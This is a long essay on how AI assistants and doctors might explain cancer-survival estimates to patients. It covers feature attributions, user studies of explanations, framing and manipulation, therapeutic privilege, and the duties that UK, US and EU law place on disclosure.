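A patient may understand that 80 of 100 women like her are alive after ten years without the drug and still ask, "Why 80?" She could be asking for any of four things.

| What she wants to know | One-sentence answer |
|---|---|
| Who the figure describes | "It comes from women of your age and stage who had the same operation." |
| Which of her details moved it | "Your early stage raised the estimate above the average, and your age lowered it a little." |
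| Why some women die | "In some women, a few cancer cells had spread before the operation and later grew elsewhere." |
| Why her doctor suggests the drug | "About 4 more women in 100 are alive with it, and your doctor thinks that outweighs the 3 who have a serious complication." |

The doctor's reason includes a judgement about what matters, which the patient may not share.

People easily confuse the details that raised or lowered an estimate with the causes of death, and even researchers do this. *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models*, a paper on explaining the risks of radiotherapy for breast cancer, describes explaining as presenting the causes of what we observe. But most risk models only find patterns in past patients' records, and those patterns may have nothing to do with what makes people ill.

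### How software splits up a prediction

Feature-attribution methods take the difference between a patient's prediction and the average prediction and divide it among her details, or features. The best known, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory for sharing winnings among cooperating players.

Suppose a calculator that uses only stage and age predicts, on average, a 70% chance of being alive after ten years without the drug, and predicts 80% for the invented patient. With her stage filled in and age averaged over the other patients, it predicts 82%. With only her age filled in, it predicts 66%. The credit each feature gets depends on which is filled in first, so SHAP averages the credit over both orders.

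| Order | Stage | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Stage first | +12 (70 to 82) | −2 (82 to 80) |
| Age first | +14 (66 to 80) | −4 (70 to 66) |
| Average | +13 | −3 |

The contributions add up to her prediction: 70 + 13 − 3 = 80. Ten features can be added in more than 3.6 million orders, so software usually takes shortcuts instead of trying every order. A waterfall chart shows the result as bars that step up or down from the average to the patient's figure.

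The contributions also depend on the comparison group. If the calculator's data covered only women with early-stage cancer, the average might be 83%. Her 80% would then be 3 points below average, and the explanation would change from "your stage raised your chances" to "your age lowered them".

The units can mislead too. Many programs report contributions in log-odds, a scale that statistical models use internally. *Interactive Diabetes Risk Prediction Using Explainable Machine Learning* (2025) describes a dashboard on which one person's prediction rises from 1.393 to 2.27, which means from a chance of about 80% to about 91%. That is a rise of 11 points, but the same step from a 50% chance would be a rise of 21 points. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a tutorial for clinical researchers, describes one patient's contributions, which add up to about −19 percentage points,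 as a risk about 36% lower than average. Both figures can be right, but the 36% is a relative difference and sounds nearly twice as large. An assistant should report contributions in points out of 100.

### Why a contribution is not advice

A patient who learns that some detail lowered her estimate will wonder whether she can raise it. Suppose the calculator predicts worse survival for women who are very thin or very heavy, and this patient's weight contributes −2 points. She can't tell from the −2 whether gaining or losing weight would improve the prediction. Even if gaining weight would improve it, her real chances may stay the same. Some women are thin because their cancer has already spread, and for them eating more would change only the prediction.

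The diabetes dashboard makes this mistake easy to make. Difficulty walking was one of the features that raised one person's predicted risk, but it could be a result of diabetes. The dashboard's developers nevertheless write that such insights "can guide individualized interventions".

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about an applicant for a higher credit limit, whose predicted score came with a SHAP chart. All nine could tell which features mattered most. But four thought a feature's contribution showed how the prediction would change if that feature changed, and three took the chart as advice on what to change. One said the top features "contributed negatively, so their values were low and we need to increase them".

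In a larger online experiment, 158 people saw SHAP charts and answered ten questions. Six of the questions had no answer in the charts, so the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". People who had only a chart and a short note answered 68% of the answerable questions correctly, but recognised only 29% of the unanswerable ones.

Other participants had first practised with a chatbot. They recognised 50% of the unanswerable questions if the chatbot had pointed out what the chart could not show, and 66% if it had also given them a different explanation that answered their question. Their accuracy on the answerable questions also rose, to about 80%, so they had not simply learned to choose "cannot tell". However, the chatbot groups spent about six minutes longer on the study, so some of the gain may come from practice.

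In the interviews, showing people more charts without correcting their misreading did not reliably help. Some used the new charts to confirm what they already believed. An assistant that notices a misreading should therefore explain it before giving more information.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would alter an AI system's prediction. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, studied whether such explanations change what people think would work in the real world. They asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group heard nothing about AI, another learned that an AI system predicted a salary below £30,000, and a third also read counterfactual explanations, such as that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

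People who read the explanations were more willing to recommend the changes than people in either of the other groups. However, they believed no more strongly that the features predicted salary than did people who saw only the prediction. The explanations seem to have changed their view of what causes a high salary, although the effect was small.

In a second experiment with 271 people, some also read a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations and that the explanations do not show what causes higher salaries. These people were about as willing to recommend changes as people who had seen only a prediction. They read the note on its own page and again before the questions, so a line of small print might have less effect. Tešić and Hahn expect the explanations to have at least as large an effect on topics people know less about than salaries, which would include most medical predictions.

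### What IVF patients wanted explained

Patients often ask about factors a calculator leaves out, which SHAP can't explain because it only attributes a prediction to the features in the model. In *Patient-Centred Explainability in IVF Outcome Prediction* (2025), Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues analysed feedback on the British IVF calculator from 48 patients and 14 health professionals. All the professionals found its results understandable, but some patients did not, as Sivaprasad and Reiter had also reported.

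Apart from display faults, the most common comments were questions about characteristics missing from the model. These questions were not on the standard list of questions about AI that the researchers used to sort the comments. One patient with severe endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere, assumed that her real chance was lower. The modellers left endometriosis out because it did not significantly predict live births in their data, but this explanation is not on the website.

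A patient may ask, "Why didn't you ask about my condition?" The developers may have tested the condition and found that it made no difference, or earlier research may have ruled it out. It may matter, but the data may have included too few patients with it to measure how much. Or the developers may have had no information about it. An assistant could store the correct reason for each common condition and give it when a patient asks. For endometriosis, it should add that a condition with little effect on average might still matter in severe cases.

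Sivaprasad and colleagues then surveyed people with experience of IVF and interviewed four of them. Only 11 survey responses were usable, and 8 of those came from people with a master's degree or doctorate. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants rated their understanding at 0.86 on average but scored 0.76 on questions about the calculator's graph. Those who rated their understanding higher tended to score lower and trust the tool more. With 11 people these patterns could be chance, but they suggest that trust may depend on feeling informed rather than being informed. The study shows what patients ask for, but it did not test new explanations to see whether they would help.

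### A diabetes forecast with a chart of reasons

In *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction*, Ngai, Bradbury and Homm (2026) tested an interface that gave reasons for its predictions. It showed a sample patient's risk of type 2 diabetes beside the population average, with a waterfall chart of the "top risk drivers". Users could also change the patient's age, weight and smoking status and see how the prediction changed.

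The 15 participants were the researchers' lab-mates, classmates and relatives. Their average age was 28, and most had a background in science or engineering. They imagined that the data were their own and explored each half of the interface for five to eight minutes. They then rated their understanding of each part, and the researchers scored their actual understanding from interviews.

Of the nine people compared, six understood the results and charts better than they thought, and eight the adjustable controls. This is the reverse of the IVF result, but neither study is large enough to settle the matter. The researchers ran no statistical tests, and the gap may partly reflect generous marking.

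The interviews are more informative. One participant didn't know what "T2D" meant. Others couldn't tell whether the percentage was the chance of having diabetes now, within ten years or over a lifetime. So the chart broke down a percentage in detail when some participants didn't know what it measured. One participant thought the waterfall chart was "not helpful at all" to the average person and that bar charts were easier because people had seen them before.

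The controls made participants trust the interface less, because lowering the weight sometimes raised the predicted risk and changing the smoking status made no difference. When a user changed the weight, the program kept everything else the same, including cholesterol. This could produce a combination unlike any real patient in the data, for which the prediction may be meaningless. A patient who saw her predicted risk rise might conclude that she should not lose weight. Developers should not give patients such controls unless the model has been built to predict the effects of those changes.

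### How researchers have tested explanations

Very few studies have tested explanations with patients. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 studies in which people assessed explanations from a working medical AI system. Medically trained people were the main participants in 75 of them, and only three tested how people with a health condition used the explanations. SHAP was the most common method, used in 17 studies, and the average study had 34.5 participants. The search ran to May 2024 and excluded 18 studies whose participants lacked relevant knowledge, so there is somewhat more research on lay people than these counts suggest.

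Many tests also rely on people's opinions of their own understanding:

- In *ContextualSHAP* (2025), lay people rated SHAP charts as easier to understand with added text, and easier still when the text fitted their background.
- *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-based Explanations through Information Retrieval* (2025) describes three displays of a 27% risk of arm lymphoedema, a swelling that can follow breast cancer treatment. Participants rated how interpretable and useful each display was.
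- Clinicians in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* reported understanding a model better with explanations, and feature attributions helped slightly more than the other types.

Such ratings can't detect the misreadings that Xuan and colleagues found, because people who misread a chart usually think they have understood it. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* calls for studies that compare a prediction alone, a prediction with an explanation, and a prediction with both an explanation and a statement of uncertainty. Nobody appears to have run such a trial with patients asking about survival.

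### Averages, labels and stories

A comparison is an easier kind of reason to give, because it puts a number in context without explaining how the model works. Ancker and colleagues graded the evidence on the effects of adding comparisons and other context to a probability.

| Addition | How large the chance seems | What people intend to do |
|---|---|---|
| The average person's chance | Inconsistent results | No change (moderate evidence) |
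| The chance of something else, such as a car accident | No change (moderate) | No change (weak) |
| A label such as "normal" or "positive" | Stronger reactions, up or down (weak) | No findings |
| Stories about people who were harmed | Larger (moderate) | Changes in the direction of the story (moderate) |
| Steps that reduce the risk | Smaller (weak) | No findings |

Telling a patient the average person's chance can distract her from the decision. The invented patient has to weigh 4 extra survivors against 3 serious complications, and neither number changes if her outlook is better than average. Someone who hears "you're doing better than most" may feel that she doesn't need the drug. A comparison with healthy women is more informative. Suppose 94 of 100 women her age without cancer are alive after ten years. Then about 6 of the 20 deaths among women who don't take the drug would probably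 have happened even without cancer.

Labels such as "high" can add information to a number, because few people know whether a given risk is high for a particular disease. *Beyond Fracture Probability* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that patients often think a fracture risk of 20% or more is low or intermediate, although doctors class it as high. But "high" usually means above the threshold at which guidelines recommend treatment. An assistant that uses the label should state the threshold, so that the patient can see that the label reflects other people's judgement about when treatment is worthwhile.

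Stories are the riskiest addition. In two experiments by Betsch and colleagues, anecdotes swayed people's intentions even when they also had the numbers, and people judged a risk to be higher when more of the stories described harm. Another study found no effect on intentions, but it concerned recreational drugs, about which people may already have had firm views. If an assistant tells the invented patient one story about a woman who had a serious complication and one about a woman who didn't, the complication will seem as common as its absence. A fair set would need 97 uneventful stories for every 3 with a complication. An assistant should therefore not use stories to convey how likely a complication is, though a patient's account may help to show what it is like.

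### What the event would mean

Nguyen argues that a bare probability leaves out what people most need to know. Fracture risk calculators typically produce one percentage, which doesn't tell patients that about 20% of people who break a hip die within a year, or that more than half don't regain their earlier mobility in that time. In a survey of 332 women in 11 places around the world who had osteoporosis or were at risk of a fracture, almost all thought it important to discuss the consequences, but only 56% had received any information about their risk from a health professional.

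Calculators also leave out the benefit of treatment. Nguyen gives the example of a 68-year-old woman with a 13% chance of a fracture within five years. BONEcheck, a tool Nguyen helped develop, would also show that treatment could cut this to about 8%, and that if she had a fracture, her chance of another would be 17%. It would give her a "skeletal age" of 71.7, her real age plus the years of life she is likely to lose because of fracture risk.

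The evidence for restating risk as an age is mixed. A review that Nguyen cites found that "heart age" made people feel more at risk and more upset than a probability did, but found little evidence that it changed behaviour by itself. An age also leaves out the probability, so an assistant that gives an age should still give the 13%.

The case for describing consequences is stronger, but no randomised trial has yet compared BONEcheck with a single percentage. Nguyen acknowledges as a limitation that patients did not help choose all of BONEcheck's displays. Part of Nguyen's aim is to get more people treated, but a patient who declines treatment after hearing the consequences may have decided well.

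When the assistant explains the side effects to the invented patient, it should say what happens to the 3 women who have a serious complication, such as whether they recover within months. It should explain the consequences of the cancer coming back just as carefully, and only if she wants to hear about them.

### When to give reasons

Supporters of explanations argue that reasons help people trust a prediction when it deserves trust and doubt it when it doesn't. The IVF patients' doubts about missing conditions support this, since a truthful answer could either reassure them or confirm that the figure doesn't fit them. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) reports that, for charts explaining biased models of loan decisions, trust was lower when comprehension was higher. People who understand that a model is biased have good reason to trust it less.

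The argument against giving explanations is that they take effort to read and can leave people confident in a wrong conclusion. A frightened patient already has to take in 80, 84 and 3, and a waterfall chart could add a dozen more numbers. In the studies of loans, salaries and credit, people misread even simple explanations, and the consequences would be worse for a patient who changed her diet or refused a treatment because she misread one.

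Giving reasons on request avoids much of this burden, but patients may not know what they can ask. In the IVF survey, nobody asked unprompted how the model reached its prediction, but 6 of the 11 people chose that question from a list. In *A qualitative Interview Study Investigating Patient, Health Professional, and Developer Perspectives*, patients generally wanted to see all the features behind a risk, including those they couldn't change, with plain labels instead of medical-record terms such as "hyperemesis" (severe vomiting). Some wanted to see an AI system's output before an appointment, while others wanted someone to explain it to them.

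The best compromise is to include a few reasons every time and offer the rest. An assistant should always state the reference class, and when there is a treatment to decide on, what the treatment changes. It can then offer a short list of questions, such as "What affected my estimate?", "What did the calculator leave out?" and "Why does this cancer come back?" (Whether the law entitles a patient to an explanation is a separate matter.)

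The assistant shouldn't write the list of contributions itself. In Xuan and colleagues' system, a language model worked out what the user wanted to know, and ordinary code calculated the explanation from the prediction model. If the language model generated the survival figure itself, any contributions it lists will be a further guess.

If the invented patient asks what affected her estimate, the assistant could write:

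"The calculator's average is 70 in 100, and your figure without the drug is 80. Your early stage adds about 13, and your age takes away about 3. These are patterns among past patients, so they don't show what you could change to improve your chances. The figure for the drug is different because it comes from a trial that compared women who took it with similar women who didn't."

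## How the duties of a machine and a clinician differ

A doctor and an AI assistant could describe the hypothetical patient's drug to her in the same words, but the doctor also has legal duties to her, which courts developed over decades with human clinicians in mind. Nobody can sue a program or take away its licence, so any duty for an assistant falls on the company that builds it or the clinic that offers it.

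### What a patient is entitled to hear

The leading British case is the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Mrs Montgomery had diabetes, and the chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth was about 9–10%. Her doctor did not mention this risk. The doctor told the court that most women with diabetes would ask for a caesarean if they knew about it, and that she thought caesareans were against their interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he suffered a severe injury.

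British courts had often judged a doctor's failure to mention a risk by the Bolam test, under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would have done the same. The judges rejected that test for decisions about which risks to mention, because those decisions are a matter of respecting the patient's right to choose, not of medical skill. A doctor must now take reasonable care to ensure that the patient knows of any material risk. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would.

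According to the judgment, whether a risk is material depends on its probability, what the event would do to the patient's life, how much the treatment matters to her and what the alternatives are. For the invented patient, a 3 in 100 chance of permanent heart damage is clearly material, while the same chance of a brief rash may not be. If she plays the violin for a living, even a tiny chance of numb fingers is material. The information must also be comprehensible. Bombarding a patient with technical detail, or getting her to sign a form, doesn't fulfil the duty.

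The American counterpart is *Canterbury v. Spence*, decided by a federal appeals court in Washington in 1972. A surgeon operated on a 19-year-old's back without telling him that the operation causes paralysis in about 1% of patients, and the patient became paralysed. The court held that a jury should decide whether the surgeon ought to have mentioned the risk, based on what a reasonable person in the patient's position would find significant. Most American courts at the time considered only what doctors customarily disclosed, and states still differ on which test to use.

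The American judges refused to go further and require doctors to disclose whatever the individual patient would find important, because a doctor could hardly know that. An assistant can ask the patient what matters to her. The British judges rejected the objection that consultations are too short for such discussions. That objection does not apply to an assistant, which can talk for as long as the patient likes.

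### Withholding a risk for the patient's own good

Both courts allow a narrow exception, often called therapeutic privilege. In Britain, a doctor may withhold a risk if she reasonably considers that disclosing it would seriously harm the patient's health. The American court described patients who become so ill or distraught on hearing a risk that they can't make a rational decision, or who might suffer psychological damage. It required the doctor to produce evidence for the exception, because the doctor usually holds that evidence.

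Neither court lets a doctor stay silent because the patient might refuse a treatment the doctor thinks she needs. Mrs Montgomery's doctor had that motive, and the judges ruled that the exception did not cover it. (A patient who asks not to hear about risks is exercising her own choice, so the exception isn't needed.)

The ethics code of the American Medical Association (AMA) is stricter than either court. Under the AMA's *Withholding Information from Patients*, keeping information from a patient without her knowledge or consent is unacceptable except in an emergency when she can't make decisions. The AMA adopted this position in 2006 (O'Reilly, 2006). Doctors may still spread the information over time to suit the patient's wishes and ability to take it in, but they should follow a definite plan so that a delay doesn't become permanent.

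The argument for letting an assistant use the exception is that a disclosure does the same harm whoever makes it. Suppose a patient has told an assistant that she stopped eating after her last scan and can't stop thinking about death. If a doctor could lawfully withhold a frightening figure from her for now, an assistant that has to state it gives her worse care. The assistant may also have read months of her messages, while the doctor on duty has never met her.

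The argument against letting an assistant use this exception is that it depends on a judgement about one patient, which an assistant would have to make by checking every patient for warning signs. Suppose that 1 patient in 1,000 would suffer serious harm from hearing her prognosis, and that the assistant recognises 90% of these patients but also flags 5% of the others. Among 100,000 patients, it would flag 90 of the 100 at risk and 4,995 of the other 99,900. If it withheld the prognosis from everyone it flagged, about 98% of them would not have been seriously harmed by hearing it, and none of them would know that it had withheld anything.

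A doctor who judged by the same signs would make the same mistakes, but she can consult a colleague or an ethics committee, speak to the patient again next week, and defend her decision afterwards. An assistant on a phone at home usually has none of these checks. The rarer the danger, the larger the share of false alarms among the patients it flags.

It is better for an assistant to delay a figure openly than to withhold it secretly. The assistant can say, "I do have a figure. You've told me you are very low tonight, and I'd like you to have someone with you when you hear it. Can I help you reach the ward's phone line?" This falls within the AMA's allowance for staged disclosure, because the patient knows the figure exists. If her doctor has invoked the exception and recorded it, an assistant linked to her records can follow the doctor's instruction, provided the instruction expires and the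 assistant never gives her a false answer in the meantime.

### Someone has to choose the frame

An assistant that gives only the facts must still mention either the 84 survivors or the 16 deaths first, and either the benefit or the complications first. The order changes what some patients decide, so whoever chooses it influences the patient, even if they choose carelessly. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defend "nudges" partly on this ground. A nudge steers people by the way it presents a choice, without removing any option. They argue that if steering is unavoidable, it might as well be towards what is good for people.

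Designers can't present risks neutrally, but that doesn't justify choosing a presentation by how many patients take the drug. Some presentations, such as giving both 84 and 16, leave less room for influence than others, and designers can choose by how well patients understand the drug.

A developer who leaves the language model to decide how to report risks is still responsible for any tendencies it learned from its training text, which includes drug advertising. Those tendencies will be harder to explain than a deliberate choice.

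### Reasons to hold assistants to a stricter duty

The first reason people give is scale. Suppose one wording leads 5 more women in 100 to take the drug. A doctor who sees 40 such women a year changes two decisions, while an assistant that advises 100,000 women changes 5,000. Some doctors lean towards treatment and others against it, so their influence partly cancels out across a country, but an assistant's influence always goes the same way. This is a strong reason to test the wording before release, but not to tell each patient more than a good doctor would.

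An assistant can't see distress, but this is a weaker reason to give it different duties than it seems, because doctors in the same room often misjudge what patients want or fail to respond to their emotions, as the Dutch survey and the VOICE trial found. Attentive doctors also ask, though an assistant has to ask more often to make up for what it can't see.

Commercial interest is a reason to worry about both clinicians and AI assistants. A clinic may earn money from each infusion, though Mrs Montgomery's doctor distorted her choice with no financial motive that the court mentioned. A company, unlike a doctor, can show 20 versions of the same message to thousands of patients, measure which one sells the most of the drug, and keep using it. This process can select a deceptive message even if no employee intends to deceive. A rule for patient-facing assistants should therefore forbid developers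 from choosing wording by its effect on uptake and require them to disclose who pays for the product.

Lack of accountability is the most serious of these concerns. A doctor who misleads a patient can be sued, reported to the regulator and stripped of her licence. Many people who ask an AI never consult anyone who is accountable in this way. TechTarget's *Can docs integrate AI chatbots into the patient-provider relationship?* cites a March 2026 survey by KFF, an American health research organisation, in which 42% of patients who used AI to learn about their health did not follow up with a professional. In a separate August survey of 1,250 insured adults, 15% had acted on medical advice from AI without first consulting a doctor.

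Lawsuits would be a poor remedy even if courts applied the rules for doctors to companies. Under *Canterbury v. Spence*, a patient can recover damages only if the undisclosed risk happens to her and a prudent person who knew of it would have declined the treatment. Suppose an assistant fails to mention a complication that affects 3 in 100 patients to 1,000 women who then take the drug. About 30 of them have the complication and might have a claim, but the other 970 have none, though they were equally misinformed. Patients whose doctor omits a risk face the same problem, but a single doctor misinforms fewer people.

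The American court made doctors produce the evidence for withholding information because they are usually the only ones who have it. By the same logic, a company should keep a record of which calculator an assistant used, which details it entered, which version of the model answered and what the patient saw. Without that record, a patient with a complaint has only her memory of the chat as evidence.

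### How evenly doctors explain risk

A stricter duty for machines would be hard to defend if it held them to a standard that few doctors meet. In *Scoring Physician Risk Communication in Prostate Cancer Using Large Language Models*, Lopez-Garcia, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied what doctors tell patients, using transcripts of 20 consultations with men whose prostate cancer had not spread. For each of five topics, an earlier computer model picked the five sentences per visit most likely to be relevant. The researchers then removed the irrelevant ones, which left 487 sentences.

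Two trained annotators scored each sentence, with the three sentences before and after it, from 0 to 5. A score of 0 or 1 meant the doctor gave no estimate, and 2 meant an estimate in words, such as "low risk". Scores from 3 to 5 required a number, with higher scores for details such as a time horizon, the risk with and without treatment, or the patient's own characteristics. The table groups their scores.

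| Topic | No estimate | Words only | A number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlook for the cancer | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| Life expectancy | 48% | 5% | 47% |
| Erectile dysfunction | 42% | 11% | 46% |
| Incontinence | 45% | 18% | 36% |
| Irritative urinary symptoms | 78% | 2% | 20% |

Men in these consultations were far more likely to hear a figure for their cancer than for the side effects of treatment. An assistant that gives every patient the same fact box would remove that imbalance.

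The percentages are of passages, though, not whole visits, so a doctor may have given a precise figure in one passage and none in the other four. Nobody measured what the patients understood, and 20 visits are too few to represent the profession.

The scores also rise with detail, whether or not the detail is sound. One doctor told a patient, "This nomogram is saying that you're going to live 11 years," which presents an estimate as a fixed lifespan. (A nomogram is a chart or calculator that combines a patient's details into a prediction.) The passage would still score 3 under the rules because it also gives a 47% chance of dying of the cancer without treatment. Another passage gave the risk of death with and without treatment, then said that treatment "roughly cuts the risk of the cancer in half". It scored 4, although relative differences like this one make treatments seem more effective.

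Lopez-Garcia and colleagues then had GPT-4o do the scoring. When given worked examples and step-by-step instructions, it agreed with the final human scores at 85 to 92 across the five topics, on a scale where 100 is perfect. The two annotators had agreed with each other at 83 to 87 before they settled their differences. Each test used only 50 to 60 passages, but the result suggests that a hospital could check many consultations cheaply.

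The same scoring would work on an assistant's answers, and auditors can test a machine much more extensively than a doctor. Jackson and colleagues put 800 prompts to each chatbot and found that anxious wording led them to leave out numbers. No researcher could put the same question to a doctor 800 times. The experiment also shows that assistants aren't consistent by default, so developers have to build in consistency and keep testing for it.

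The doctors' uneven record therefore weakens the case for keeping patients away from a good assistant, though it doesn't excuse a poor one. Doctors and assistants should both tell a patient the material risks in a form she can use. The company has stricter obligations in testing, record-keeping and the choice of defaults, where it has more power than any doctor.

### Hearing it from a doctor, a machine or both

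Patients are divided about AI. In a September 2026 survey that TechTarget cites, a quarter of patients said they would be comfortable with AI replacing their doctor, and 46% with AI replacing their therapist. Data from the appointment-booking company Zocdoc, also from 2026, suggest that many patients prefer to keep their AI use separate from their doctor's care. In those data, 39% of patients feared that their doctor would judge them for using AI, yet 77% of doctors felt positively about patients using it. A patient who hides a chatbot's forecast from her doctor loses the chance to have it corrected, so an assistant that gives a prognosis should encourage her to take the figure to her appointment.

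People's survey answers may not predict how they feel when the subject is their own cancer. The ASCO Post's *LLM-Based Preoperative Patient Communications Alleviate Anxiety, Physician Workload* reports a randomised trial from a Shanghai cancer centre that researchers presented at a conference in February 2026. The patients were men with newly diagnosed prostate cancer awaiting surgery to remove the prostate. Before surgery, 130 had the standard conversation, and 138 had that conversation plus personalised answers from an AI system based on a language model. The doctors who talked to the men didn't know which group each man was in.

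Patients asked about 13 questions each. Afterwards, the typical anxiety score was 3.5 in the AI-assisted group and 6.5 in the other group, on a scale from 0 to 21 where mild anxiety starts at 5. Conversations with doctors averaged 10.8 minutes with AI assistance and 19.4 without it. (The article prints "19.4 months", evidently a mistake.) Doctors also rated their workload lower with AI assistance, at 37 compared with 54 on a standard questionnaire.

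These results are encouraging for a machine and doctor working together, but they concern mood and time. The trial report includes no measure of whether the men understood their risks better. Lower anxiety could come from good explanations or from false comfort. The men had already chosen surgery, so the trial doesn't show how the answers would affect a decision. The researchers assigned patients by hospital room, and roommates can affect each other's mood. If the analysis treated roommates as independent, the results would look more certain than they are.

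In an exploratory analysis, the AI system appeared to improve anxiety and mood even without a doctor's consultation. That finding needs its own trial, especially for bad news. The patient at the Boston practice who became anxious when AMIE listed a possible cancer had a doctor to talk to afterwards. To separate the effect of a prognosis from the effect of who delivers it, researchers would have to give patients the same prognosis in the same words from a doctor, an assistant, or an assistant with a doctor's follow-up, then measure both understanding and distress that day and weeks later.

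### Recommending the drug

Doctors are expected to give advice as well as figures. An older version of the American ethics code, reprinted in AMA (2012), required them to present the facts accurately and make recommendations in line with good practice. The British judges likewise expect a doctor to explain why she thinks one option is medically preferable, once the patient knows the considerations on each side. She must not pressure the patient to agree.

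It is tempting to limit an assistant to information, because a recommendation from a machine reaches so many people. But a patient who asks, "Should I take it?" has a real need, and an assistant that only repeats 80, 84 and 3 doesn't meet it. The trouble is that those figures don't contain an answer. Suppose she counts a death as 1, a serious complication as some fraction w, and the burden of months of treatment as some fraction b. For 100 women like her, the drug's net benefit is

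4 − 3w − 100b

The last term is multiplied by 100 because every woman who takes the drug bears the burden of treatment, while only 4 benefit and 3 have a serious complication. If a complication is a fifth as bad as dying (w = 0.2) and she finds treatment a minor nuisance (b = 0.01), the result is 4 − 0.6 − 1 = 2.4, and the drug is worth taking. If she dreads treatment as much as a 5 in 100 chance of dying (b = 0.05), the result is 4 − 0.6 − 5 = −1.6, and declining is reasonable. The calculation is crude because it ignores when each event happens and assumes that the drug causes all 3 complications, but it shows that no assistant can recommend the drug without knowing how she feels about the treatment.

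Few patients could put numbers on w and b, and an assistant shouldn't ask them to. It can make a conditional recommendation instead: "If the extra chance of being alive in ten years matters most to you, taking the drug makes sense. If the burden of months of treatment outweighs that for you, many people would think it reasonable to decline. Which is closer to how you feel?" It can also report what her doctor or a guideline recommends and why. Only someone accountable for the advice should tell her unconditionally to take the drug, and at present that is her doctor.

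### When persuasion becomes manipulation

An assistant that recommends a drug will sometimes try to persuade the patient, and persuasion is not wrong in itself. A doctor who says "I think you'd regret turning this down, and here is why" gives the patient an argument she can reject. Manipulation exploits a predictable mistake. Giving the drug's benefit as a relative difference and its harm as an absolute chance is manipulative in this way, even though both figures are true.

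A practical test is whether the wording would still work if the assistant told the patient why the developer chose it. Reporting deaths as well as survival so that patients can see both would pass, but reporting the benefit as a relative difference because more people then take the drug would fail. Another check is whether the developer would use the same wording for a rival's product.

Even a little manipulation isn't justified by the drug being good for her. Mrs Montgomery's doctor reasoned in much the same way about caesareans, putting what she thought was good for the patient ahead of the patient's own choice. The judges said that doctors must not use the exception for harmful information to stop a patient from making a choice they think is bad for her. This applies more strongly to an assistant, which usually knows less than a doctor about what is good for the particular patient.

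### The law in Europe

*Article 5* of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices* that the ban applies only when all its conditions are met together. One condition is that the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

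The Commission's guidelines on the ban don't require any human intent to deceive, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), so the ban could cover wording that software has selected by trial and error. The guidelines exempt "lawful persuasion", which may appeal to emotions as well as reason but must explain the system's objectives and how it works. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* also notes that the ban applies only to distortion that goes beyond such persuasion.

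A drug seller's assistant that gave benefits as relative risks and harms as absolute risks might break this ban, since a serious complication is a significant harm. But the company would reply that each figure was true, and an individual patient would struggle to prove that she would otherwise have declined the drug. The ban will probably catch only flagrant cases, so it can't replace good design.

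The EU changed the Act's timetable in July 2026 through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. These are the dates that matter most for assistants:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to make clear that the user is talking to an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
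| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

One reason for the delays is that technical standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records two missed deadlines and only one published standard for high-risk systems. A prognosis tool that counts as a medical device and needs outside assessment will therefore not face the Act's high-risk duties until 2028, though medical-device law already applies to it. The UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023* reports that the Commission proposed in December 2025 to amend the Annex I list as part of a reform of the device rules, so this arrangement may also change.

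Providers must already design chatbots so that people know they are interacting with AI, as the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* explains. Article 50 also requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated output, which help software detect AI text but don't show a patient whether a figure such as "84 in 100" came from a source or was generated by the AI. Knowing where the figure came from is much more useful to her than knowing that she is talking to a machine.

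The Act's right to an explanation currently covers a person affected by a decision that an organisation takes on the basis of a high-risk system listed in Annex III (European Commission, *Article 86*). The right doesn't apply when an assistant tells the invented patient her chances, because she makes the decision herself. Even if a hospital used such a tool to decide who gets the drug, the right would often not apply, because medical devices come under the Act through Annex I.

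Data-protection law may help her more in that case. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person, and entitles her to meaningful information about the logic involved. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, explains that the AI Act's right applies only where these provisions don't already give her one. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a probability score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on the score. A hospital that refused a treatment mainly because of a computed survival score could well fall under that ruling.

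### The law in the United States

Federal law treats software for doctors differently from software for patients. Decision-support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), one is that the software lets a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its current guidance on these criteria on 6 January 2026, replacing a version from 2022.

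The exemption from device regulation covers software for health professionals, so it doesn't fit software for a patient at home. The CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, calls decision support for patients and caregivers "generally device territory". The new guidance relaxes enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, but National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) describes this as a concession for software that advises health care providers. The same survival calculator could therefore be exempt when an oncologist uses it but a regulated device when a patient does.

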